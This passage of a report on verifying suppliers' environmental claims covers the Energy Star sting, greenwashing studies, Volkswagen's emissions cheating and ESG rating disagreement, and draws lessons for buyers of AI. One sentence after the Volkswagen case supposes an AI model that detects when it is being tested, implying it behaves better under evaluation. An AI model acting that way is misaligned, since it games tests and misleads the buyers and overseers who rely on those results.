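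A manufacturer can respond quickly when many buyers share a requirement. In July 2012 Apple withdrew its computers from the EPEAT register, but it returned within days after San Francisco officials said that city departments would have to stop buying them. San Francisco was a small customer for Apple, but federal agencies and many universities used the same register. Later that year EPEAT reviewed whether very thin notebooks, some with glued-in batteries, met its criteria. It passed them, in part because it accepted that a computer with an external port such as USB could count as upgradeable. Pressure from buyers had brought Apple back to the register, but the criteria were worded so loosely that Apple did not have to redesign its notebook.

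### Certificates without changed practice

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) compared about 3,000 American plants that were major sources of air pollution and found that those certified to ISO 14001 complied better with the Clean Air Act than those that were not. Their companion study the same year, *Covenants with Weak Swords*, found that certified plants also cut their emissions more. But plants choose whether to certify, and well-run plants may be more willing to, so certification may not explain all of the difference. Potoski and Prakash tried to correct for this statistically, but no such correction is complete. A plant that certifies only because a customer such as Ford insists may also behave differently from one that volunteers.

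Boiral (2007), in *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, studied nine certified Canadian organisations and found that much of the system was ceremonial, with procedures and documents that satisfied the auditor but had little to do with daily work. The study shows how superficial compliance can happen, but nine cases are too few to establish how common it is. Aravind and Christmann (2011), in *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, compared certified facilities and found that some had put the standard into practice much more thoroughly than others. Those that had implemented it poorly had worse environmental performance.

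Certified plants can therefore show a benefit on average even if many of them changed very little. A customer who sees only the certificate cannot tell whether its supplier's plant is one of those.

### Twenty products that did not exist

ISO 14001 auditors visited the companies they assessed, but for most of its history Energy Star relied on manufacturers to attest that their own products qualified. In 2007 the EPA's inspector general warned that the agency had not verified most of the efficiency figures that manufacturers reported, and that companies could sell products under the label before sending in any test results.

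GAO investigators then tried to cheat the programme, as the agency's *Energy Star Program* (2010) recounts. They invented four manufacturers and gave them websites, rented mailboxes and mobile phones. All four became Energy Star partners within two weeks, and nobody from the programme called or visited. Between June 2009 and March 2010 the investigators submitted 20 fictitious products. The programme approved 15, rejected two and had not answered on the other three when the investigation ended.

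Investigators posing as manufacturers submitted fake products to Energy Star, which approved a computer monitor in 30 minutes. It also approved a petrol-powered alarm clock the size of a small generator. EPA officials said that an automated system had probably approved the clock because its efficiency figures were plausible, and that most likely no one had read the description. The picture of a "room air cleaner" on its maker's website showed a space heater with a feather duster and fly strips attached. When the investigators claimed that a dehumidifier was 20% more efficient than any on the programme's list, the programme asked whether the figure was right and accepted an email confirming it. Real companies found the fake manufacturers on the Energy Star website and asked to place orders.

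Only four of the 20 products needed any verification by a third party, and these four are the most useful part of the test for anyone designing a requirement:

| Product | What the investigators submitted | What officials did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilating fan | A claim that a named industry institute had tested it | Asked the institute | Rejected |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | No valid certification from a designated laboratory | Enforced the requirement | Rejected |
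| Room air cleaner | A blank where the safety file number belonged | Accepted an emailed assurance | Approved |
| Decorative light string | Results from an invented laboratory | Had not replied when the test ended | Unknown |

On paper, the air cleaner and the fan faced similar third-party checks, but an official contacted the third party only about the fan. A buyer of AI that receives an evaluation report from a vendor can likewise ask the evaluator, at almost no cost, whether it wrote the report and which version of the model it tested.

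Officials told the GAO that the threat of prosecution would deter manufacturers from making false statements. The warning on the forms cited the wrong title of the US Code, and some forms had no warning.

The GAO tested only the checks before approval, so it did not show that real manufacturers were cheating on any scale. The EPA replied that there were other checks. Builder's *Government Fortifies Energy Star Product Testing* reports the agency's statement that 98% of the products it tested in a 2009 review met the requirements. Competitors also tested each other's products and reported violations, and the Department of Energy had ordered LG to take the label off some refrigerators after rivals complained. But the EPA itself tested no labelled products from 1992 to 2001 and only 244 models between 2002 and 2009, when more than 40,000 carried the label.

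### Did the reform of Energy Star work?

The EPA and the Department of Energy had already agreed in 2009 to tighten the programme, and the GAO's findings added to the pressure. Since January 2011, new products have needed outside certification, based on tests in an EPA-recognised laboratory, before they can carry the label. Houde describes the current process as a hybrid in which some manufacturers can still simply submit a list of products. According to both the GAO's 2011 review and ENERGY STAR's description of its controls, outside certification is generally required, so his account may reflect exceptions or an earlier practice.

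The second change was testing products after they had been labelled. Each year, certifiers must test at least 10% of the models they have certified, according to *ENERGY STAR Testing and Verification*. They take products from shops or warehouses where they can, and the manufacturer may not choose the sample. The EPA can nominate up to half of the models, and the certifiers pick the rest at random. If a model fails, its maker has 20 days to respond before the EPA decides whether to disqualify it. The EPA has no statutory power to fine anyone under the programme, but many manufacturers told the GAO that they could not sell in many markets without the label, so losing it is a serious penalty. They also complained about the cost of certification, and some were considering labelling fewer products.

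Certifiers completed tests on 1,218 models in 2023, about five times as many as the EPA had tested in the eight years to 2009. EPA's *ENERGY STAR Labeled Products* (2024) gives a compliance rate of 94% and lists 74 disqualified models, some of which may have failed in earlier years. A comparison in ACHR News' *AHRI program exceeds EPA compliance rate* (2013) suggests that the rate was about 93% in 2012.

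Measured compliance fell from 98% to 93% after the reform and then barely moved. The fall probably reflects broader and more targeted testing rather than worse products. The early tests concentrated on a few high-volume categories, while the later ones cover far more kinds of product and include models that the EPA nominated, some because of earlier failures. A separate rate for the randomly chosen models, published every year, would be a much better measure of progress. The reform clearly closed the route that the GAO had used, since an invented product would now need a careless or complicit laboratory.

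Light bulbs are the nearest thing to a test of the new system. Lighting accounted for 45 of the 74 disqualifications in 2023. Many brands buy bulbs from the same few factories. From 2013, when a brand's compact fluorescent bulb failed testing, the EPA made the brand test more models from the same factory and document better quality control there. The EPA says that disqualifications of these bulbs then "decreased meaningfully", but it offers no comparison group, and shops were replacing compact fluorescents with LEDs in the same years. Still, tracing faults back to a shared supplier seems a sensible approach for AI, where many products run on a few companies' models.

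The programme's future management is less settled. The EPA and the Department of Energy finalised a transition plan for it in September 2026 (Freedman, *Supporters hopeful as DOE, EPA finalize Energy Star transition plan*, 2026).

### When buyers had leverage

The buyer's share of the market mattered, though several buyers together could make up for a small share. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result where government buys only a small share of the product. In American construction, governments pay for about 26% of maintenance and repair work. LEED was also new, and owners of certified buildings could charge rents 3–5% higher, so developers had their own reasons to follow. *Engaging Supply Chains in Climate Change* (Jira and Toffel, 2013) studied suppliers that received CDP's questionnaire. Suppliers were more likely to answer when more of their customers asked, and when those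 customers seemed committed to using the answers. Answering does not show that a supplier cut its emissions, but a supplier that won't answer is unlikely to be cutting them because of the customer.

Repeated dealing between buyers and suppliers also helped. *Greening the Supply Chain* (Delmas and Montiel, 2009) examined which car-parts suppliers adopted ISO 14001 after carmakers demanded it. Suppliers with highly specialised assets were more likely to comply, presumably because they had the most to lose if the relationship ended. With AI, the buyer often depends on the vendor instead, because it may have built its systems around that vendor's model.

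Checks after a contract was awarded probably mattered most, because they can show whether a supplier follows a standard in practice or has only adopted it on paper. *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards* (Christmann and Taylor, 2006) surveyed Chinese companies certified to ISO 9000, the equivalent standard for quality management. These certified companies put the standard into practice more fully when customers monitored them and when they expected customers to punish a failure.

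Newer evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Ma and Guan (2026), in *Buyer Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Environmental Governance and Supplier Environmental Controversies*, followed 2,505 foreign suppliers of US-listed companies from 2020 to 2024. Suppliers whose customers described using AI to monitor environmental risks had fewer environmental controversies the following year, especially in countries with better regulation. Ma and Guan measured this monitoring by what customers claimed in their annual filings. Companies that write at length about such systems may also choose cleaner suppliers in the first place.

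## How common is greenwashing, and what reduces it?

Buyers get most of their information about a supplier's environmental record from the supplier. Some of that information is greenwashing, a term that covers several kinds of conduct, and a check that catches one kind can miss another.

A company can greenwash by making a false claim, such as advertising a refrigerator as "the highest energy class" when it has an A++ label and the scale runs to A+++. It can make a vague claim, such as "gentle on our planet", which nobody can disprove because it has no definite meaning. It can disclose selectively, publishing only its good figures, so that every number is correct but the overall picture is wrong. Or it can join a scheme with a reassuring name without changing its practices. A careful reader can spot a vague claim without help, but selective disclosure is much harder to detect because the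 reader needs the figures the company left out.

### Counting misleading claims

Both slogans come from *Environmental claims in the EU*, a study for the European Commission by McGuinn, McNeill and colleagues (2020). It covered a random sample of 1,305 products in online shops and 1,616 advertisements, in 52 categories from bananas to airlines. About 35% made an explicit environmental claim, in words or with a logo. In 23% of the whole sample, or about two thirds of the pages and advertisements with an explicit claim, assessors found at least one claim that seemed unclear, ambiguous, inaccurate or impossible to verify.

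Legal experts then spent about a day on each of 150 claims. They classed a claim as misleading if it was unclear, inaccurate or not substantiated by the company. Eighty claims met that definition. The experts found 54 unclear, 47 inaccurate and 61 unsubstantiated, and 31 were all three.

Those 80 claims are the source of a much-repeated statistic on the European Commission's *Green claims* page, that 53% of green claims "give vague, misleading or unfounded information". McGuinn and colleagues had mostly selected claims that the first assessors already suspected, so the 53% does not measure the failure rate of green claims in general. They also warned that the results were not always conclusive.

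The same caution applies to a sweep of company websites by national consumer authorities. The European Commission's *Screening of websites for 'greenwashing'* (2021) reports that the authorities examined 344 "seemingly dubious" claims and had reason to believe that 42% were false or deceptive. They found vague wording in 37% of cases and no easily accessible evidence in 59%. British authorities led a parallel sweep of nearly 500 websites and found possibly misleading tactics on four in ten, according to Delano's *4 out 10 website green claims misleading or exaggerated*. The British regulator had not yet decided at that stage whether any of the companies had broken the law.

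| What the assessors examined | How they chose it | Share with a suspected problem |
|---|---|---|
| 2,921 shop pages and advertisements | At random within 52 categories | 23% |
| 150 claims from those pages and advertisements | Mostly claims already under suspicion | 53% |
| 344 claims on company websites | Claims that looked dubious | 42% |

The 23% is the most useful of these figures, although it depends on the opinions of people who saw only the page or advertisement. The results also depend on how strict the criteria are. Twelve of the 80 misleading claims were accurate and well supported, and failed only because the wording was vague. Without them, the rate drops from 53% to 45%. One organic beef product failed because its packaging lacked the official EU logo, which is a different kind of fault from selling ordinary beef as organic.

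None of these counts is weighted by the harm a claim conceals, so a vague slogan on a milk carton counts as much as a false emissions figure. They are also of little use for measuring selective disclosure, since the assessors mostly judged what companies had chosen to publish. Researchers would need an independent record of what each company did.

### What the power companies left out

American electric utilities provided such a record. From the mid-1990s, companies could report cuts in their greenhouse gas emissions to a voluntary registry run by the US Department of Energy. Utilities also had to report their fuel use to a federal regulator, and a corporate officer had to certify those figures. Since power stations at the time had no practical way to capture carbon dioxide, researchers could calculate emissions from the fuel burned.

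*Strategic environmental disclosure* (Kim and Lyon, 2011) found that utilities in the registry, taken together, reported reductions while their emissions rose, whereas utilities that stayed out reduced theirs. Participation had no significant effect on a company's carbon intensity. In an early version of the study, 323 of 550 reports came from companies whose emissions had gone up, according to *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (University of Michigan, 2007).

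The rules let the companies choose what to count, so they did not have to lie. A utility could report on the whole company or on a single project. It could measure the reduction against a past year or against an estimate of what its emissions would otherwise have been. If it built a coal plant that added 500,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and improved an old one to save 50,000, it could report the saving as a project and leave out the new plant.

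Companies also had a reason to make their reductions look large. Consultants advised them that voluntary cuts might delay regulation, and in 2002 President George W. Bush promised transferable credits to companies that could show real reductions. The Department of Energy concluded in 2005 that it had no authority to award them, as Lewis (2025) recounts in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations*. The department tightened the rules in 2006 to require company-wide figures, but suspended the registry in 2011.

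Later voluntary figures have had similar problems. Stanny (2018), in *Reliability and Comparability of GHG Disclosures to the CDP*, compared the emissions that large American utilities reported to CDP with those they had to report by law. The CDP totals should have been larger, but for some companies they were smaller. According to E&E News' *‘Unrig the data.’ How utilities embellish carbon cuts*, the utility AEP sold a huge coal plant but left the plant's emissions in its totals for earlier years, so the sale looked like a cut even though the plant kept emitting under its new owners.

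An AI buyer who asks for "examples of safety testing" gives the vendor the same freedom the registry gave the utilities. The buyer would do better to name the tests, the model version and the period covered, and ask for every result.

### Joining a scheme in place of acting

The American chemical industry's trade association created Responsible Care in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster damaged the whole industry's reputation. All members had to adopt its ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to work at reducing pollution but did not specify by how much. Each company assessed its own progress, and by the time of the first large study, the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

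That study, King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used the Toxics Release Inventory to follow 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by toxicity. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees, separately for each industry branch and year, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction. This way, a plant did not score badly just because it was large or in a dirty branch.

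Members had higher emissions than comparable non-members in 1990, and their relative performance then improved more slowly. King and Lenox suggested that dirtier companies had more to gain from the association's reputation. Outsiders could not tell the clean members from the dirty ones, which is a version of the problem Akerlof described in the used-car market.

The evidence that membership itself slowed improvement is weaker. When King and Lenox compared companies with their own earlier records, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it was not a strong test either. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, so many members improved, but King and Lenox found no sign that they improved faster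 than non-members.

A later study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), estimated that membership in the scheme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. The study examined 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and corrected statistically for the fact that companies chose whether to join.

King and Lenox had proposed that such schemes need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". The association partly adopted this idea by making outside certification compulsory from 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared 821 plants inside and outside the scheme between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents.

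This is probably because the certifiers examined management systems, as they do under ISO 14001, so a plant could pass without reaching any particular level of emissions. But Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite other researchers who found voluntary programmes quite effective. One of those studies looked at the EPA's invitation to cut 17 chemicals, which had numerical targets and was backed by compulsory data.

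### A car that recognised the test

Volkswagen sold its diesel cars in the United States as "clean diesel". American regulators tested emissions in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers and followed a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during tests and turned them down on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

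The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, discovered the problem while trying to show that diesel cars could be clean. It hired engineers at West Virginia University, who used portable instruments to measure the emissions of three cars on ordinary roads. In 2014 they reported that, although both Volkswagens in the test had passed in the California regulator's laboratory, on the road the Jetta exceeded the emissions limit by 15 to 35 times and the Passat by 5 to 20 times.

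Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars for a software update. California tested the updated cars and still found excess emissions. Volkswagen admitted using software to cheat emissions tests only in September 2015, when regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 models. About 11 million cars worldwide contained the cheating software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the US and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, and the scandal has cost it more than €30 billion in all.

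Volkswagen's software let its cars pass the official emissions test without a forged certificate or a bribed laboratory. An honest, independent tester who followed the official procedure would have passed them, even on a second visit. The fraud failed because someone measured the cars outside the conditions that the software was written to detect. Regulators already had reason to test this way, since seven makers of truck engines had settled a similar case in 1998. The European Union added road tests for new car models in 2017. An AI model that can detect when it is being tested would pose the same problem for a buyer.

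### Why companies do it

*The Drivers of Greenwashing* (Delmas and Burbano, 2011) defines a greenwashing company as one that has poor environmental performance but communicates positively about it. The paper attributes greenwashing partly to customers, investors and competitors, who give companies reasons to look green, and to weak and uncertain regulation, which lets companies pretend with little risk of punishment. Inside the company, managers may have bonuses tied to marketing targets, and the marketing department may not know what the factories do. Managers may also be too optimistic, or approve a green advertisement without considering what it would take to make it true.

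The account is a framework built from earlier research, so it does not show how much each cause matters. But it explains why prosecuting liars would not remove all greenwashing. A penalty for lying does not deter a manager who believes a misleading claim. Requiring someone outside marketing to approve the claim might work better.

Delmas and Burbano emphasize regulation, but public attention may help too. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, by Marquis and Toffel (later published with Zhou), examined 4,750 listed companies from 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. It measured selective disclosure as the gap between the share of relevant environmental indicators a company disclosed and the share of its environmental damage those indicators covered. A company that disclosed eight indicators out of ten, but left out the two responsible for 80% of its damage, would score 80% on the first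 measure and 20% on the second, a gap of 60 points.

Companies that did more environmental damage had smaller gaps, particularly in countries where they faced more scrutiny. Marquis and Toffel argue that heavy polluters expect activists and journalists to check their reports, so they have more to lose by hiding the worst figures. Countries with active environmental groups and a free press differ from others in many ways, so the study can't establish that scrutiny caused the difference. It also measured how honest the reports were, and a company can report its pollution honestly without reducing it.

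Kim and Lyon's findings on scrutiny are less consistent. In the 2007 account of their work, registry participants were more often in states with many environmental group members. But the published version found that pressure from such groups made companies less likely to take part.

### What the law now forbids

The European Union has concentrated on vague claims and weak labels. The European Commission had counted 230 sustainability labels in the EU and found that half of all green labels had weak verification or none. Since September 27, 2026, under a 2024 directive, companies selling to consumers may not:

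- use a general claim such as "eco-friendly" unless they can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance
- display a sustainability label that has neither a certification scheme nor a public authority behind it
- describe a whole product as green when the claim is true of only one part
- call a product carbon neutral because they have paid for emissions cuts elsewhere

A company that advertises a future target, such as net zero by 2040, must publish a detailed plan and have an independent expert review its progress regularly. National authorities enforce the rules. When they act together against an infringement in several countries, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in those countries.

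The EU has not adopted the companion law on specific claims, the proposed Green Claims Directive. It would have required companies to have an accredited verifier approve their evidence before making a claim. The European Commission's *Consumer protection* (2023) presented the proposal as a way to protect honest companies from unfair competition. In June 2025 the Commission said it intended to withdraw the proposal, citing the burden on very small businesses, and negotiators cancelled their last scheduled meeting. The proposal has been stalled since. A company can therefore still advertise "30% less water" without prior approval, and the authorities can challenge the claim only afterwards.

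Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers, without going to court first. Australian courts have imposed large fines, including A$12.9 million in 2024 on the fund manager Vanguard for overstating how it screened an "ethically conscious" bond fund. Vanguard had not screened most of the fund by value. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's Green Guides tell marketers not to make unqualified claims of general environmental benefit, as The Fashion Law notes in *Nearly 50% of Companies’ Sustainability Claims Are “Exaggerated, False, or Deceptive”*. The guides are not themselves binding, so the commission must still prove that a claim was deceptive.

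The new EU rules cover sales to consumers, so a city buying buses or a company buying steel has to write its own definition of an acceptable claim into the tender.

### Does strict policing silence honest companies?

Companies sometimes keep quiet about real environmental improvements, a practice called "greenhushing". Critics of strict rules argue that honest companies will say less if any imperfect claim can bring a fine or a lawsuit. Buyers would then lose useful information, and companies would get less credit for improving.

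The argument has some theoretical support. *Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) models a company that may disclose good news, bad news or nothing, and an activist group that may punish it for disclosing only part of its record. Under some conditions, the threat of punishment leads the company to disclose less. A company that does not know its full record has good reason to stay silent, because publishing one success invites questions about everything else.

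Evidence that companies under-report is easier to find than evidence that the law causes it. *Greenhushing* (Font, Elgammal and Lamond, 2017) studied 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District and found that they told customers about only 30% of their sustainability practices. The businesses were worried about putting off guests, not about regulators. In a 2022 survey by South Pole, nearly a quarter of companies with science-based climate targets did not plan to publicise them. South Pole sells climate advice and carbon credits, and a survey of intentions can't show what the companies would have said under looser rules.

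The utilities provide better evidence because researchers could see what they had actually done. Kim and Lyon (2014), in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*, took 54 registry participants from 1995 to 2003 and calculated

X = (R − A) / R

where R is the reduction a company reported and A is the reduction it achieved. A company that reported 100 tonnes and achieved 40 has an X of 0.6, which is exaggeration. One that reported 100 and achieved 150 has an X of −0.5, which is undue modesty.

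Many companies exaggerated their environmental efforts, but many others understated them, even though the registry hardly policed anyone. Growing companies tended to exaggerate, probably because they needed permits and goodwill from regulators. Companies in deregulated markets tended to understate their efforts, especially when profits were low, which Kim and Lyon attribute to fear that shareholders would see environmental spending as waste. Outside scrutiny weakened the effects of both growth and low profits, so in this case it seems to have reduced both exaggeration and understatement. That scrutiny came from environmental groups, voters and state inspectors, not from heavy fines for misleading claims.

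Canada has come closer to testing the objection. In June 2024 it began requiring companies to support claims about the environmental benefits of their business with an "internationally recognized methodology", a term the law did not define. Within days, the Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands companies, removed almost everything from its website. Some of that material may have been accurate, but the competition authority was already investigating the alliance's advertising, so the removal is poor evidence that the law silenced honest companies. The government nevertheless proposed removing parts of the law in November 2025, saying it was causing some companies to slow or reverse their environmental efforts.

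Undefined terms are probably a bigger reason for careful companies to stay silent than strict penalties are, because a company can't tell in advance whether its evidence will be good enough. A buyer can reduce that uncertainty by stating which figures it wants and how bidders should calculate them. It can also discourage silence by requiring answers, since a bidder that leaves one blank may lose the contract. Bidders may be franker if the buyer keeps their answers confidential, but then journalists, campaigners and competitors cannot check them.

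## Why do sustainability ratings disagree?

Few buyers or investors have time to check a company's environmental claims themselves, so many rely on a firm to do it. An ESG rating is the score such a firm gives a company for its environmental, social and governance performance. Two well-known raters can give the same company very different scores in the same year. If a buyer requires bidders to have a minimum score, its choice of rater may determine which companies can bid.

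### How raters build a score

ESG ratings date from the 1980s, when specialised investors such as religious organisations wanted to screen the companies they owned. Financial data companies such as MSCI, Moody's and S&P Global have since bought many of the early raters.

A rater first chooses categories, such as emissions, labour practices and lobbying, and then chooses indicators for each one. For labour practices, one rater may look at staff turnover while another counts court cases brought by workers. Indicators can describe a company's policies, results or scandals. If a company has not published a figure, the rater has to estimate or assume one. Finally, the rater gives each category a weight and adds up the weighted scores. Anyone who publishes a scorecard of AI developers has to make the same choices.

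### How much the ratings differ

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) is the most detailed comparison, using six raters' ratings of the same 924 companies for 2014. It measures agreement with correlations, where 1 means two sets of scores move together perfectly and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Ratings compared | Average correlation between raters |
|---|---|
| Overall ESG rating | 0.54 |
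| Environmental score | 0.53 |
| Social score | 0.42 |
| Governance score | 0.30 |
| Credit ratings, for comparison | 0.99 |

Correlations between pairs of overall ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. The raters rarely reached opposite conclusions, but a company that one rater, Sustainalytics, placed in the top 10% could be below average according to others. If a buyer accepts only companies with above-average scores, and scores follow a bell curve, two raters with a correlation of 0.54 will disagree about whether to admit roughly one company in three, compared with fewer than one in twenty at a correlation of 0.99.

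An earlier version of the study is still widely quoted. It covered five raters and found an average correlation of 0.61 between their ratings, according to MIT Sloan's *Why ESG ratings vary so widely*.

ESG raters have no agreed definition of good performance, and companies have had wide discretion over what to report. Credit raters have an easier job because they all estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and they work from accounts that follow standards developed over a century.

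### Where the disagreement comes from

To measure how much of the disagreement came from each step in building a rating, Berg and colleagues sorted all 709 indicators used by the six raters into 64 categories, such as water or product safety, with a separate category for any indicator that only one rater had. For each company, they averaged each rater's indicators within a category to get a category score. They used regression to estimate the weights that best reproduced each rater's published ratings from its category scores. The weighted scores accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in the ratings, depending on the rater.

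They could then split the difference between any two ratings of a company into three parts:

- Scope is the part that comes from categories only one of the raters covers.
- Measurement is the difference that would remain in the shared categories if both raters used the same weights.
- Weight is the rest of the difference.

An invented example shows the arithmetic. Raters A and B score one company in three categories, where 0 is an average company.

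| Category | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions | +6 | 0.5 | +2 | 0.3 |
| Labour practices | +4 | 0.5 | −2 | 0.5 |
| Lobbying | not covered | none | −6 | 0.2 |
| **Overall rating** | **+5.0** | | **−1.6** | |

The ratings are 6.6 points apart. Only B covers lobbying, which lowers its rating by 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 points, so the difference in scope accounts for 1.2 points of the gap.

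Measuring the next part requires a common set of weights. Berg and colleagues estimated theirs with a regression on both raters' scores, but a simple average will do here, which gives 0.4 for emissions and 0.5 for labour practices. The measurement part is then

0.4 × (6 − 2) + 0.5 × (4 − (−2)) = 1.6 + 3.0 = 4.6

The remaining 0.8 points come from differences in weight. A weights emissions 0.1 above the common weight, which raises its rating by 0.6, and B weights them 0.1 below, which lowers its rating by 0.2. Scope explains 18% of the gap, measurement 70% and weight 12%. If the raters agreed only on weights, their ratings would still be 5.8 points apart.

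Berg and colleagues did this for every company and every pair of raters, and calculated how much each part contributed to the variance of the differences. On average, measurement contributed 56%, scope 38% and weight 6%. In the earlier version, with five raters, the figures were 50.1%, 36.7% and 13.2%.

Differences in weight contributed little to the disagreement, even though the raters had quite different priorities. The three most important categories for KLD, an American rater, were climate risk management, product safety and executive pay. For Moody's they were diversity, environmental policy and labour practices.

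Some measurement disagreements concerned plain facts. Whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board is a matter of public record, yet the correlation between raters on this was only 0.59. For lobbying, the correlation between one pair of raters was negative, so companies that scored higher with one tended to score lower with the other.

The exact split is uncertain because it depends on which raters are compared and which statistical method is used. Much of the scope part comes from MSCI, the only rater that explicitly scored companies' exposure to an issue as well as their management of it. Averaging the ten pairs of raters that do not include MSCI gives about 67% for measurement, 23% for scope and 10% for weight. But an alternative statistical method made scope as important as measurement.

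The boundary between scope and measurement also depends on how broadly the researchers define a category. Sustainalytics had 21 indicators on supply chains and S&P Global had three, and the researchers treated these as different measurements of the same thing. If they had matched only identical indicators, they would have found no overlap and attributed the entire disagreement to scope. Weight played a small role in every version of the analysis, so a buyer probably can't reconcile two ratings by adjusting the weights.

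### The rater effect

Berg and colleagues found that a rater who scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others too. They call this the rater effect, and psychologists know it as the halo effect. Random errors alone would not explain it, because they would be unrelated across categories.

Knowing which company a category score belonged to explained 22% of the variation in scores. Knowing which rater had assessed the company as well raised this to 38%. The rater still added 15 percentage points after allowing for companies being better in some categories than in others. At S&P Global, a tenth of the categories were enough to explain three quarters of the overall rating.

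One possible cause is that raters assign analysts to companies instead of categories, so an analyst's general opinion of a company affects all of its scores. Another is that some raters will not give a company a good score on an indicator if it left the matching question on their questionnaire blank, however well it performs, and a company that skips one question may skip many. The study could not establish which explanation was right.

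A buyer that scores AI vendors on several kinds of safety could have the same problem if one person scores each bid on every criterion. Giving each criterion to a different assessor would be a cheap precaution.

### Does more disclosure bring agreement?

In *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019) found that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. They compared the scores that MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters gave to 5,637 companies between 2004 and 2016, and measured each company's disclosure with a score from Bloomberg. Investors who distrust ratings often ask companies to publish more. More disclosure does seem to help with credit ratings, where raters disagree more about opaque borrowers.

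Companies that choose to disclose a lot may differ from others in ways that also make them hard to rate. Christensen and colleagues therefore looked at countries and stock exchanges that made ESG disclosure compulsory at different times. Afterwards, disagreement about the affected companies rose relative to disagreement about companies with no new requirement.

*Why is corporate virtue in the eye of the beholder?* argues that raters treat missing information in similar ways. If a company doesn't report on an issue that matters in its industry, raters assume that it performs badly, and on a minor issue they assume that it is average. But once the company publishes an injury rate, each rater has to decide whether that rate is good. The published version adds that raters disagree more about outcomes than about policies. A rater can easily check whether a company has a safety policy, but judging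 its injury rate takes more interpretation.

Some findings don't fit this account. Christensen and colleagues found that disclosure mainly increased disagreement about environmental and social performance, and suggest that raters share a clearer idea of good governance. But Berg and colleagues found that ratings correlated least on governance. Berg also told MIT Sloan that raters diverge when data are missing, because each finds its own substitute. Disclosure and missing data could both increase disagreement, depending on whether raters happen to fill a gap in the same way.

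When a company discloses nothing, agreement among raters also means very little, because they may share the same guess. The finding is therefore a better reason to decide in advance what counts as a good figure than to ask companies for less information. A buyer can do this in a tender by publishing the threshold along with the question.

Serafeim warns in *ESG*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that ESG measurement has mostly covered activities and not outcomes. ISO 14001 certificates had the same weakness. A buyer who asks about policies because raters agree on them more readily may run into the same problem.

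### Scores that changed afterwards

Investors test a rating by checking whether it would have helped them in the past. This works only if the old scores are the ones raters gave at the time. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) compares two copies of the company scores for 2011 to 2017 from Refinitiv, a large rater now called LSEG, one downloaded in September 2018 and the other in September 2020.

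Between the dates of the two copies, Refinitiv announced a new method and applied it to past years too. Among other changes, it began giving companies zero instead of 0.5 on some measures they did not report. The median overall score was 18% lower in the newer copy, and the median environmental score was 44% lower. Only 70% of the top tenth of scores were the same in both copies.

The original environmental and social scores did not predict stock returns. In the rewritten data, returns were about 0.94 percentage points a year higher for each standard deviation increase in a company's score. Investors could not have earned these higher returns by following the ratings, because the rewritten scores did not exist at the time.

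Refinitiv also changed scores without announcing it. Berg, Fabisik and Sautner downloaded the data again in February and March 2021, six weeks apart, and found that 86% of the historical scores had changed, mostly by small amounts. Only 6% of companies had any change in their underlying data. Some of the score changes may be innocent, because Refinitiv ranks companies against others in their industry or country, so correcting one company's data can change its competitors' scores.

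The researchers suspect a commercial motive. Investors pay for these ratings and prefer ones that appear to predict returns, so a rater gains by strengthening that link after the fact. The pattern is consistent with this motive but doesn't show that anyone at Refinitiv intended it. A company spokesperson rejected the study's claims, according to Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?*. In January 2021 Refinitiv began selling a separate subscription to scores as they stood on past dates. Anyone who relies on a vendor's score in a contract should save a dated copy.

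### Are the ratings useless?

Christensen and colleagues quote SEC commissioner Hester Peirce, who said that ratings vary so widely and give "such bizarre results" that they can hardly guide investment. In 2022 The Economist argued that investors should give up on ESG and focus on the environment, or perhaps on carbon emissions alone.

*The Signal in the Noise* (Berg, Jay and colleagues, 2023) argues that the ratings contain much noise but also real information. The researchers treated each score as a mixture of a company's true performance and the rater's error, or noise. They used scores from up to seven other raters to predict the part that the raters share, and estimated that noise made up more than 60% of a score. After they corrected for this noise, the link between scores and stock returns more than doubled and became statistically significant.

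This result shows that raters pick up something in common, though it may not be good conduct. They all read the same company reports, so if a company exaggerates, they can all make the same mistake. Investors who buy highly rated shares can also push up the price, whether or not the company deserves its rating. The result is therefore more useful to an investor than to a buyer who wants to know how a supplier behaves.

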